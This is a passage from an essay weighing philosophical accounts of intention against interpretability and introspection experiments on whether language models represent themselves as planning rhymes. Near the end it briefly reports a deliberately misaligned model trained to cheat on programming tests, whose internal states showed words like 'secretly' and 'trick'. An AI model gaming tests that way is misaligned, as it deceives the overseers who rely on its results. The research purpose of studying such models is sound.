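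With the J-space removed, Sonnet 4.5 described its own stream of consciousness in flat, mechanical language. It did the same when the researchers asked it to imagine another person opening a letter or waiting for bad news, so this effect does not tie the J-space to a self either. The paper reports signs of self-monitoring after a model's training as an assistant, but those tests did not involve planned rhymes.

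## What representing oneself as a planner requires

A state can guide what a system does later without representing the system as doing the guiding. A thermostat's setting controls when the heating comes on, but nothing in the thermostat represents the thermostat as controlling anything. A representation of "rabbit" at a line break could guide a couplet in the same way. The fifth claim about planning, that the model represents itself as planning, also requires the model to represent itself as guiding what it does later. Philosophers disagree about whether every intention already includes some of this self-representation.

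### Plans that limit later choices

Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains intentions by the part they play in a person's later thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman holds that an intention controls what people do, tends to persist without reconsideration, and gives them a starting point for working out how to achieve what they intend. For example, someone who decides to give a talk in St. Louis next year stops asking whether to go, starts working out how to get there, and turns down an invitation to speak elsewhere on the same day. The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* calls this last effect a "filter of admissibility", because existing plans exclude some options from the start.

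Desires don't have to fit together in this way. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of wanting to play basketball today and also to finish a paper, while knowing there is no time for both. Having both desires is reasonable, but intending to do both would be irrational.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent that has limited time to think and uses plans to reduce further reasoning. By default, the agent discards options that conflict with its plans, unless an option is important enough to override this filter. A program could do this by comparing each new option with a stored list of actions, without representing the list as its own. A system can therefore have much of what Bratman requires of a planner without representing itself at all.

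Backward planning resembles a small version of this filter, since planning to end on "rabbit" makes the model less likely to write an opening like "His hunger was a powerful". But at the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku had active features for both "rabbit" and "habit", and only one of those words could end the line. On Bratman's account, the model had not yet settled on an ending, so it did not intend to write either word.

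Another of Bratman's examples fits this situation better. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that the player can hit either target but not both. Trying for both is sensible because each is hard to hit, but intending to hit both would be irrational. Bratman concludes that the player can aim at a target, and even hit it intentionally, without having intended to hit it. Two candidate rhymes could similarly both influence a line until one is selected.

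### Intentions that refer to themselves

Harman (1999), in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind*, a collection that includes an essay from 1976, argues that an intention has to refer to itself. The argument applies to ordinary intentions, where the person would not do the thing without intending to:

1. People who intend to do something believe that they will do it.
2. They have no reason to believe this unless they also believe that their intention will lead them to do it.
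3. They must therefore have some idea of how the intention will lead to the action, and this idea is part of what they intend.
4. So the intention is about its own role in bringing the action about. If it were about a second intention instead, that one would need a third, and so on without end.

Harman supports this with the case of Mabel, who intends to drive to Ted's house and kill him. As she backs out of her driveway, she runs over Ted without seeing him. She intended to kill Ted and she does, but she does not do what she intended, because her intention does not lead to his death in the way she planned. Harman adds that none of this reasoning needs to be conscious.

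An intention that refers to itself doesn't necessarily refer to the person who has it. Harman's longer examples do include the person. Carol, who intends to meet Jim for lunch, pictures herself arriving because of her present intention, and normally expects to keep that intention until then. Philosophers disagree about whether every intention has to be about the person who has it. *Impersonal Intentions* responds to Matthew Babb's argument that every intention does, and offers two models on which some intentions are not about the person who has them.

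John Searle reached a conclusion similar to Harman's in 1983 and distinguished two kinds of intention. *The content of intentions* (Pacherie, 2000) explains the distinction with the example of raising an arm. A prior intention comes before the action and represents all of it. An intention in action starts the movement and guides it to the end. Some actions have only the second kind, as when someone absorbed in a problem gets up and paces around the room. According to Searle, both kinds refer to themselves, because an intention to raise an arm is fulfilled only if that very intention causes the arm to go up.

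Critics including Tyler Burge and John McDowell agreed that the intention has to cause the movement, but objected that including this condition in the intention's content makes the content too sophisticated. Searle replied that a philosopher's description of an intention need not match the form in which the agent represents it, so the agent doesn't need a concept of causation or thoughts about the intention. Pacherie accepts the distinction but points out that Searle has not explained what this simpler form would be.

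In 1987, Alfred Mele replied to Harman and Searle that the main arguments for self-reference fail and that intentions don't need it. One reason to agree is that an intention can cause an action without representing that it does. Mabel's case doesn't require self-reference either. What happened didn't match her plan to drive to Ted's house and find him there, whether or not the plan referred to her intention.

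An experiment that found a genuine intention in a language model would also have found a state that refers to itself if Harman is right, but not if Mele is right. Either way, the intention alone would not show that the model represents itself.

### Intentions and predictions that come true

A prediction can also refer to itself and bring about what it predicts. Harman describes an insomniac, an example he owes to Derek Parfit, who stays awake because he believes he will. The insomniac may even realise that this belief will keep him awake, but he does not intend to stay awake. Harman distinguishes intentions from predictions by the reasoning behind them. Desires count as reasons for an intention, while a prediction normally depends only on what is likely to be true.

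Language models make this problem harder, because developers first train them to predict text. A representation of "rabbit" at the line break might be a self-fulfilling prediction of how the next line will end. David Velleman's early theory comes close to treating human intentions this way. It defines an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation that arises from a desire for its fulfilment and represents itself as such. Bratman objected that if people tend to fulfil their expectations, expecting to mispronounce a word should motivate them to mispronounce it.

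Elizabeth Anscombe's work suggests another way to distinguish aiming at a word from predicting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that when people fail to do what they intend, the mistake usually lies in what they did, not in what they believed. Researchers could apply this to a couplet by inserting a word that makes "rabbit" a poor ending. A system only predicting "rabbit" would switch to a likelier ending, while one aiming at "rabbit" might choose its next words to make that ending fit again. Switching would not rule out aiming, since a planner can also give up on a rhyme.

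### Representing oneself as in control of thought

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's idea of an epistemic agent model comes closest to describing what the fifth claim requires. *The myth of cognitive agency* (Metzinger, 2013) defines it as a conscious representation of oneself as something that can control what it knows, for example by directing its attention or working through a problem. A person has one when they experience themselves as deliberately concentrating on a sound. An epistemic agent model does not require deliberate reasoning, because representing oneself as able to control one's attention is enough.

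People often plan without an epistemic agent model, because this model is missing when their minds wander. Metzinger cites studies in which people's minds wandered for 30–50% of their waking lives. During these periods, people often plan future events, and their thoughts still feel like their own, but they don't represent themselves as controlling these thoughts and cannot deliberately stop them. Metzinger estimates that people lack this kind of control for about two thirds of their conscious lives. But his figures for an average day, which include dreams and which he calls conservative, add up to 631 of 1,207 conscious minutes, or just over half.

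Metzinger also warns against confusing what a thought is about with how it arises. A person can daydream about making a careful decision without deciding anything. Similarly, a model can write "I am choosing my words carefully" without doing so.

Reports made afterwards can mislead too. Someone may say that they noticed they were daydreaming and turned their attention back to their breathing. Metzinger thinks their attention may sometimes have returned automatically, with the person making up the deliberate act in hindsight.

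The definition includes consciousness, which experiments on hidden states cannot establish. But researchers could use such experiments to look for a state that represents the system as controlling its own processing, and to test whether the system uses that state.

### Matching predicted and actual results

People can usually tell whether they moved their own arm or someone else moved it. The comparator account, which the neuroscientist Chris Frith helped develop, explains this sense of agency as the result of a comparison. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of the command to predict what the person will see and feel. If $u$ is the command, $s$ is the current state of the body, $f$ is the prediction and $y$ is what the senses report, the mismatch is

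$$e=\lVert y-f(s,u)\rVert.$$

When $e$ is small, people experience the movement as their own. When it is large, they tend to attribute it to something else.

Two older cases in Pacherie's article fit this account. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated patients' motor cortex, they felt a hand move but had no experience of moving it. The comparator account offers a possible explanation, which is that there was no ordinary command from which to predict the movement. William James described a patient who tried, with eyes closed, to raise a numb arm while someone held it down. On opening their eyes, the patient was surprised that the arm had not moved. No sensation from the arm had contradicted the prediction, so the patient had the experience of raising it.

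A comparator does not need to represent a self. A speakerphone prevents echoes by predicting what its microphone will pick up from its loudspeaker and subtracting that from the microphone signal. This separates the phone's own sound from the voice of the person speaking into it, but the phone does not represent itself as speaking.

Language models have the information for a similar comparison, between the probabilities they gave to possible next tokens and the token that came next. A model usually gives its own text a higher probability than text from other sources. But users can also write likely words, and a model can produce unlikely ones because the software often picks tokens partly at random. The comparison could help a model judge who wrote a word, but it would sometimes be wrong.

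### How speakers prepare words

Speakers also choose words before saying them, usually without noticing that they are making a decision. Someone who says "an accountant" must have prepared at least the first sound of "accountant" before saying "an".

In 2000 the psychologists Zenzi Griffin and Kathryn Bock tracked the eyes of people describing pictures of simple events. The speakers started to look at each person or object less than a second before naming it. This suggests that they grasped the whole event early but prepared many of the words only just before saying them.

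Fernanda Ferreira and Benjamin Swets tested in 2002 whether speakers prepare further ahead when they can. They showed people addition problems and had them say the sum, either alone or in a sentence such as "The answer is fifty-eight", where the first three words gave them some extra time to calculate. Without time pressure, harder sums delayed the start of even these sentences but did not make them take longer to say, so speakers had apparently worked out the sum before they said "The". In a second experiment, with a deadline for starting to speak, harder sums both delayed the start and made the sentences take longer to say, so speakers seemed to do some of the calculation while talking.

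How far ahead people prepare therefore depends on the situation as well as their abilities. A model could likewise improvise one couplet and plan another. The experiment is not evidence of backward planning, though, because "The answer is" can precede any number, just as "is" can precede any capital in the sentence about Texas. The timing also doesn't show whether the speakers thought of themselves as planning.

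Speakers sometimes clearly represent themselves as planning. A poet can decide to end a line on "rabbit", try several openings, and then choose "habit" instead. The poet knows which word is the current target and that the decision to change it is their own. Someone saying "an accountant" also prepares the noun before saying "an", but usually without knowing either of these things.

Metzinger (2017) considers it plausible that goals hidden from introspection drive some mind-wandering, and suggests that thoughts often move between conscious and unconscious processing, in both directions. For instance, speakers may become aware of the name they were about to say only when they cannot remember it.

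### Is a planned word an intention?

A bare planned word is a representation that causes a word to appear later and does nothing else. Most of these accounts would not call it an intention:

| Account | What an intention requires | Is a bare planned word enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | A settled plan that persists and limits later choices | No |
| Harman | A conclusion of practical reasoning that refers to its own role | No |
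| Searle, prior intention | A representation of the whole action and of the intention's role in it | No |
| Searle, intention in action | A state that guides the action and has its own causal role as part of its content | Only if causing the word is enough to give it that content |
| Velleman's early theory | A self-fulfilling expectation that represents itself as such | No |
| Anscombe | Knowledge of what one is doing and why | No |

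Bratman's answer could change if the planned word excluded other endings, shaped the words before it and survived distractions. It would then have much of the role of an intention, even if the model had no representation of itself. Mele's view also leaves this possibility open, because it does not require the word's representation to refer to itself. A small plan for a rhyme could then count as an intention on some accounts without supporting the fifth claim.

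Pacherie fills the gap in Searle's account with the work of the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, who found evidence that the brain's representation of a movement includes both its goal and the body as the source of the force that achieves it. This modest form of self-representation requires no concept of a self, but it might also be missing from a language model, whose feature for "rabbit" represents only the goal.

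### Four criteria for an experiment

None of these philosophers set out to test language models, but their accounts suggest four things to look for in a state that might represent a model as planning:

1. **The state is about the system's own plan, and not just the planned word.** It should be active when the model plans "rabbit", "green" or any other word, but not when the model merely reads that word. A probe trained on some planned words should therefore also work on others. Researchers would need to compare couplets that the model plans with couplets that it improvises, because otherwise the probe might only detect that the model is writing verse.
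2. **The state tracks changes in the plan.** If researchers replace "rabbit" with "habit", the state should come to represent a plan for "habit", and if they remove the plan, it should disappear. This should happen before the model writes anything that reveals the change. A general signal for "I am writing a poem" would fail this test.
3. **The state distinguishes the system's own plans from text supplied by others.** Researchers could give the model an unfinished couplet by someone else, along with the ending that its author has in mind, and compare this with the same couplet when the model has chosen the ending itself. The texts should be equally probable to the model, so that surprise cannot explain the difference. Chat models also receive markers that indicate who wrote each passage, so researchers should vary these labels independently of who actually wrote it.
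4. **The system uses the state to hold, revise or drop the plan.** Researchers could change the state while leaving the representation of the planned word alone. If the state does what the criterion requires, the model should then keep a plan it would otherwise have dropped, or drop one it would have kept. The changes should also suit the situation, since damage to the network could make a model lose its plan too.

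The fourth criterion is stricter than Metzinger's account. His later paper, *The Problem of Mental Action*, describes the epistemic agent model as accompanying mental actions and only "possibly" helping to cause them. A self-representation that merely accompanied planning could meet the first three criteria but fail the fourth. It would support the claim that the model represents itself as planning, but not that it uses that representation to control its plans.

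A model could also plan well without meeting any of the criteria. People may do this when they say "an accountant" without noticing that they chose the noun before "an".

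## Testing whether models represent themselves as planning

An internal state meets the four criteria for representing the model as a planner if it is about the model's own plan, changes when the plan changes, distinguishes that plan from text by others, and helps the model keep or drop the plan. Researchers do not seem to have looked for such a state while a model writes a couplet. But some have tested whether models can tell intended words from unintended ones, recognise their own writing, or monitor their own behaviour. Each of these abilities is relevant to at least one of the criteria.

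### What the planning features leave out

The planning features that Lindsey et al. and Hanna and Ameisen found do not meet the first criterion, because features for words like "green" and "accountant" are also active when a model is only reading about those concepts.

This doesn't rule out a self-representation elsewhere in the network, because the searches were unlikely to find one. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search kept only features that promoted the planned word or usually responded to it. A feature that meant "I have chosen an ending" would be active whichever word was planned, so the search would have discarded it. Attribution graphs are less selective, but they treat attention patterns as fixed. If a self-representation worked by directing attention to the line break, the graph would not show that effect.

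A network can also represent a piece of information separately from its role. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. They found that the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model toward writing "9" by default, but other features, which represented the type of expression, led it to use the 9 as an intermediate result instead. Similarly, one feature could represent "rabbit" and another could represent that it is the planned ending. The second feature might still describe only the word's role in the poem, without representing the model as having chosen it.

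### Making a model accept a word it didn't choose

The closest test of whether a model represents an intention as its own is an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It relies on prefilling, which means writing part or all of a model's reply for it. The experiment has three steps:

1. The model reads an ordinary sentence and has to say which word comes to mind.
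2. The researcher fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply.
3. The researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Models typically answer that saying "bread" was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the experiment but added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence preceding the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to answer that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason for thinking of the word.

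To measure this, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words and counted how often the model denied intending the word. He derived the injected vectors from requests like "Tell me about bread". Injecting them worked best just past the middle of the network. The count makes the effect look slightly stronger than it is, because Lindsey also counted a reply as an acceptance if the model first said it had intended the word and then backed away from its explanation.

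Two controls rule out simpler explanations. In the first, Lindsey injected the vector for a different word to test whether any disturbance makes the model accept the reply. He measured the drop in disowned words against this control or no injection, whichever had fewer disowned words. In the second, he injected the matching vector only after the reply, at the question about whether the reply was an accident. This did not have a similar effect, so having the concept active when the model answers isn't enough to make it accept the reply.

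Among nine Claude models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the others showed smaller ones. Each model's figure is its best result across five injection strengths and many layers, so some of the smaller effects could be due to chance.

The experiment is informative because the model reads the same sentence, reply and question each time, and only its earlier internal state differs. The question is also harder to answer just by repeating the injected concept. A representation of "bread" could make a model answer "bread" when asked what it is thinking about, but it doesn't by itself make the model answer that the word was intentional.

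Lindsey requires a "metacognitive representation" for genuine introspective awareness, meaning that the model must have a thought and also represent the fact that it has that thought. He acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of such representations.

### Intention, expectation and a changed reading

The model may simply check whether the reply matches what it expected. Lindsey suggests some attention heads could compare the word in the reply with the prediction stored at earlier positions. For a chat model, he treats a prediction of its own next word as an intention, because the software picks the model's words from these predictions. But the comparison could work like the mechanism in the comparator account of agency, which separates expected from unexpected results without necessarily representing a self.

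The injection may also have changed how the model understood the sentence. If the hidden states at a sentence about a painting also represent bread, then "bread" becomes a reasonable association, no matter who says it. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, which is a useful control for changes to the words themselves, but a model could copy a sentence correctly and still misjudge its topic.

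A further control could separate these explanations. Researchers could present "bread" as another person's reply and ask the model whether that person meant to say it. If the injection changed this answer just as much, the effect would reflect how well the word fits the sentence rather than the model's own intentions.

The experiment also tests intention more than planning. The word comes immediately after the prompt, so the model has no intervening text in which to prepare for it, and the researcher supplied both the word and the apparent intention. The model might have judged whose word it was only because it was asked, and not when the reply appeared.

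Lindsey's results also suggest that reporting a concept and accepting it as intended depend on different mechanisms. Opus 4.1 was best at naming injected concepts when he injected them about two thirds of the way through the network, but injecting them there did not make it accept a prefilled word as intended. A model could therefore name its planned rhyme without using the mechanism that lets it judge whether a word was intended.

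### A topic chosen before the first word

In a follow-up study, *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested choices that a model makes without an injected vector. They gave Llama-3.1-70B eight vague requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. The chat version of the model concentrated on far fewer topics than the base version for all eight requests, which suggests that it had largely settled on a topic before its first word.

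The researchers then started the reply with a different topic, such as "Haggis is", and measured the entropy of the model's next-token predictions,

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is low when the model is confident of one token and high when many tokens are plausible. The chat model had higher entropy when "Haggis is" followed the vague request than when it followed a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern.

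Finally, they asked the chat model to answer a request and then say whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. Before the model gave its verdict, they replaced the information that attention could retrieve from the request with information from a different request, leaving the answer unchanged.

| Answer the model had given | Information swapped in | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
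| A topic of its own choice | From a request for another topic | It wrongly reported a prefill in all 8 domains, for at least one timing of the swap |
| A prefilled topic | From a request for that topic | The probability of reporting a prefill fell from 56–99% to below 1% in four domains and to 16% in a fifth |

Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intended topic at the request and compares it with the answer. Their experiment is more natural than the "bread" experiment because the swapped information comes from the model's ordinary processing of another prompt.

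But that other prompt named the topic, so after the swap the model may have compared an answer about pizza with what now looked like a request for haggis. It could judge that the two didn't match without remembering any intention of its own. A better test would swap information between two equally vague requests that don't name a food but lead the model to choose different ones. A change in the verdict would then be harder to explain without a stored choice.

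The swap worked even when the researchers made it just before the model assessed its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. The result is therefore not evidence that the model represented the topic as its own choice while writing about it.

The researchers also tested whether the verdict depended on surprise, which is high when a token has a low predicted probability. They split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions that represent surprise and entropy, and a remainder. The first part left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. This counts against an explanation based only on how surprising the answer was. The model could still be comparing the topic of the request with the topic of the answer, which would not require a representation of itself.

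### Recognising its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey also compared how models process their own text and text by others, which is relevant to the third criterion. They had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then read their own and one another's answers. Every model had the lowest entropy when it read its own answers. This difference was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

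Role labels cannot fully explain the result. Llama-3.1-70B still had lower entropy on its own answers when the researchers presented all the answers as the user's text or without role labels. The base version hardly distinguished those answers from other models' answers. In OLMo-3 32B, the difference in entropy first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant's role. Further training extended it to other formats.

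However, the third criterion requires the texts to be equally probable, and they were not, since a model usually assigns higher probability, and so lower surprise, to its own text. Steering Llama toward representations of higher surprise increased its entropy, so surprise probably explains part of the difference. This signal could lead a model to respond differently to its own text without representing itself as the author.

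Models can also use style and formatting as clues to whether they wrote a text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of prefills that went against its preferences, and never mistook an unaltered reply for a prefill. But in some longer conversations, it cited hidden formatting tags as evidence, and removing the tags changed its answers substantially. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded. Recognising authorship from such clues, like recognising one's handwriting, doesn't require any memory of having planned the text.

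### Detecting an injected thought

Lindsey also asked models whether they noticed a thought that he might have injected. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word for the concept, because otherwise it could have identified the concept from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought.

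Replications in other settings suggest that this ability is real but depends heavily on the prompt. Macar, Yang and colleagues report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detected injections at moderate rates across various prompts, with no false positives. Models did best when they answered as a trained assistant. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model could detect a concept that researchers had injected earlier in the conversation. The model did so in 39.9% of cases, with a false positive rate of 0.8%, after reading a document that explained how such detection might be possible. Without the document, the injection had a negligible effect on the model's answers.

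Models can detect that something is unusual more easily than they can identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect that a concept has been injected even when they can't reliably name it. Lindsey likewise found that Opus 4.1 sometimes reported a thought after he injected a strong random vector with no known meaning.

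These results are consistent with the model having a mechanism that detects unusual internal activity. Such a mechanism would be a modest form of self-monitoring, but it would be little help in recognising a plan. A model writing verse would normally represent possible rhymes, so a planned "rabbit" should not register as unusual.

### Words for thinking, progress and strategy

The Jacobian lens shows concepts that a model could put into words, and some of these concern what the model is doing. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits, the lens showed "thinking", "imagine" and "focused" as well as "orange". When models described their own stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the lens's top ten words at 58% of the positions and layers the researchers examined, and "feeling" was at 17%.

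This is more promising for the first criterion than a feature for a particular word, because "thinking" can apply to any content. But both prompts asked for thinking, so the lens may have picked up the instruction. The word also might not refer to the model's own thinking, since it could appear if the model were writing about someone else who was concentrating on fruit.

Another prompt told the model to count to five and introspect deeply. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The model therefore seems to track its progress through a task. A planner needs some way to do this, but a model could use the same representations to follow someone else's counting.

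Gurnee and colleagues also tested a choice between two strategies. They gave the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to choose A again if the outcome was good and switch to B if it was bad. Before the model answered, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the first case and "switch" in the second. Swapping these representations reversed the model's choice.

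The strategy therefore affected what the model did, and it was more abstract than the letter the model had to write. This is good evidence that a model can represent a general course of action. It does not meet the fourth criterion, because the researchers changed the strategy itself. To meet it, they would have to leave the strategy in place and change only a representation of it as the model's own.

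### The assistant's point of view

Developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot through post-training, which mainly trains what the assistant says rather than what the user says. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training to see whether the assistant's perspective had a special role in the network.

In one example, a user mentions taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and adds that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still reading this remark, the lens showed "safe" for the ordinary dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. At the same point, the base model showed "pain" and "feels" for both doses. In nine prompts where users mentioned a recent death in passing, words like "sorry" and "grief" also tended to appear earlier in the post-trained model than in the base model, where they mostly did not appear until the reply.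 Both models wrote similar sympathetic replies.

The post-trained model seems to use the user's text to prepare the assistant's response. This could support planning, and it gives the assistant an advantage over other characters. But "WARNING" represents a danger, not whoever notices it. The model could also be predicting how the assistant will react, as a novelist does with a character. To count as self-representation, the state would have to represent the assistant's plan as the model's own.

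### Signs of self-monitoring

Three further experiments by Gurnee and colleagues come closer to self-monitoring. In the first, Sonnet 4.5 played 40 characters, from a demon to a poet. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often appeared in the lens just before it replied in character, but not when it answered as Claude. These words never ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. This suggests that the post-trained model represents a departure from its usual character, although the words could also describe the kind of text it is about to write.

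The second experiment made the model contradict its own preferences. The researchers had it choose between options with no obvious right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low, then prefilled its response with the option it had not preferred. Right after the prefill, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. The signal was much weaker in the base model, and when the prefill contained a factual error or a choice that didn't suit another person's stated views. The signal therefore seems specific to conflicts with the model's own preferences, which makes it relevant to the third criterion.

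But the model did not act on this apparent objection. In 88% of cases, it argued for the option it had not preferred, and in most of the others it ended its reply. It nearly always corrected the text or stopped after factual errors and after choices that didn't suit another person. The "BUT" signal may have other effects, but the experiment provides no evidence that the model used it to return to its original choice, as the fourth criterion would require.

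In the third experiment, the researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept appeared in the lens anyway. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept.

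"Damn" may be a reaction to the failed attempt, but Gurnee and colleagues describe this interpretation as speculative. The instruction alone could have triggered these words. The model failed to suppress the concept in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes for comparison. If "damn" disappeared when the model succeeded, that would be much better evidence that the word tracks the model's own state.

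An experiment with a deliberately misaligned model shows why such comparisons matter. Researchers had trained the model on documents about cheating in programming tasks, then on tasks where it learned to cheat. When Gurnee and colleagues began its reply with "I", the lens showed words like "secretly" and "trick", even for ordinary programming requests with no test to cheat on. They suggest that the model's misaligned disposition may be connected to its identity. But many of these words already appeared after the document training, before the model had practised cheating. The words may therefore reflect a standing association with "I" rather than a plan for the task at hand.

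### Access without a self

A model can have access to a concept without representing it as its own. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space is only weakly tied to the assistant's perspective, which would explain why removing the J-space's contents affected how the model described other people's experiences as well as its own. They raise the possibility that something like conscious access and something like selfhood could occur separately in language models.

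One earlier study found that the same internal directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a third person. If plans are represented in a similar way, the network would need additional information to mark a plan as its own. Lindsey lists it as an open question how far models tie internal states to the assistant rather than to others in a conversation.

The experiments on intentional control have a similar limit. Lindsey told models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect. Models can therefore adjust what they represent, but Lindsey notes that they may not need any awareness of their own states to do so.

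### How Claude explains a sum

A model's account of its own thinking can be fluent and wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its attribution graph showed a rough estimate that the sum was near 92 combining with a last digit of 5 to give 95. The model's explanation described carrying the 1, but the graph showed no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features when they traced the answer within the conversation that included the explanation, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method there.

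Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, while training directly shaped how it adds. Similarly, a model asked about a couplet might say that it picked its rhyme first and worked backward, because people often describe writing verse this way. That statement could be false if the model had improvised the line, and true only by coincidence if it had planned it.

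Models may sometimes have accurate access to how they make decisions, even if they explain one decision wrongly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes work by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. This shows that they knew a learned tendency, but not that a model can tell whether it is following a plan at a particular moment.

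### Does a model know itself better than others do?

An accurate self-report is better evidence of introspection if an outsider could not have produced it. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tested this by training models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and training other models to predict the first models' behaviour. A model predicted itself better than even a stronger model could. The paper interprets this as a sign of privileged access to its own tendencies.

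Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald challenged this interpretation in 2025. They argued that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, so each model should predict itself best. Once they accounted for similarity, they found no additional advantage for self-prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a middle position, concluding that models do predict themselves better because the predicting model and the predicted model have the same learned concepts, but that this doesn't require them to be aware of their own processing.

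In another paper from 2025, Song and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of introspection. It requires a system to provide information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider without special knowledge could with the same amount of computation. For a planned rhyme, the outsider could be a similar model that reads the first line and guesses how the original model will end the second. If the outsider guesses "rabbit" as often as the original model reports it, the report is not evidence that the original model has privileged access to its plan.

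Models may well fail such a test. The chat models that Dong and colleagues studied were poor at predicting the length of their own answers, although a probe could estimate it from their hidden states. Even a clear success would support only the claim that a model can report its plan, not that it represents itself as planning, just as someone can have privileged access to a tune in their head without having chosen to think of it.

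### The evidence for each criterion

A single couplet experiment could combine the separate tests. Researchers could let a model choose an ending word, replace that word with another in its hidden states at the line break, and then prefill a line that ends on either the old or the new word. If the model represents the plan as its own, it should identify the new word as the ending it intended, whichever word the line ends on. For comparison, researchers should also have it judge a couplet by another poet whose planned ending the prompt reveals. To find out whether the model had such a representation before anyone asked, they would have to look for it while the model was writing and test whether changing it affects the plan.

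| Criterion | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The state is about the model's own plan | Gurnee and colleagues found words for thinking, progress and strategy | A state that appears for any planned word, but not for improvised lines or other people's plans |
| It tracks changes in the plan | Injected concepts and swapped requests change whether a model accepts a reply as its own | A change in the state while the model is writing, before anyone asks about it |
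| It distinguishes the model's plans from text by others | Models process their own text differently, and "BUT" appears mainly when a prefill violates their own preferences | A test with equally probable texts, varied role labels and actual plans |
| The model uses it to hold, revise or drop the plan | Swapping representations of "repeat" and "switch" reverses a choice | An intervention on the self-representation that leaves the plan's content alone |
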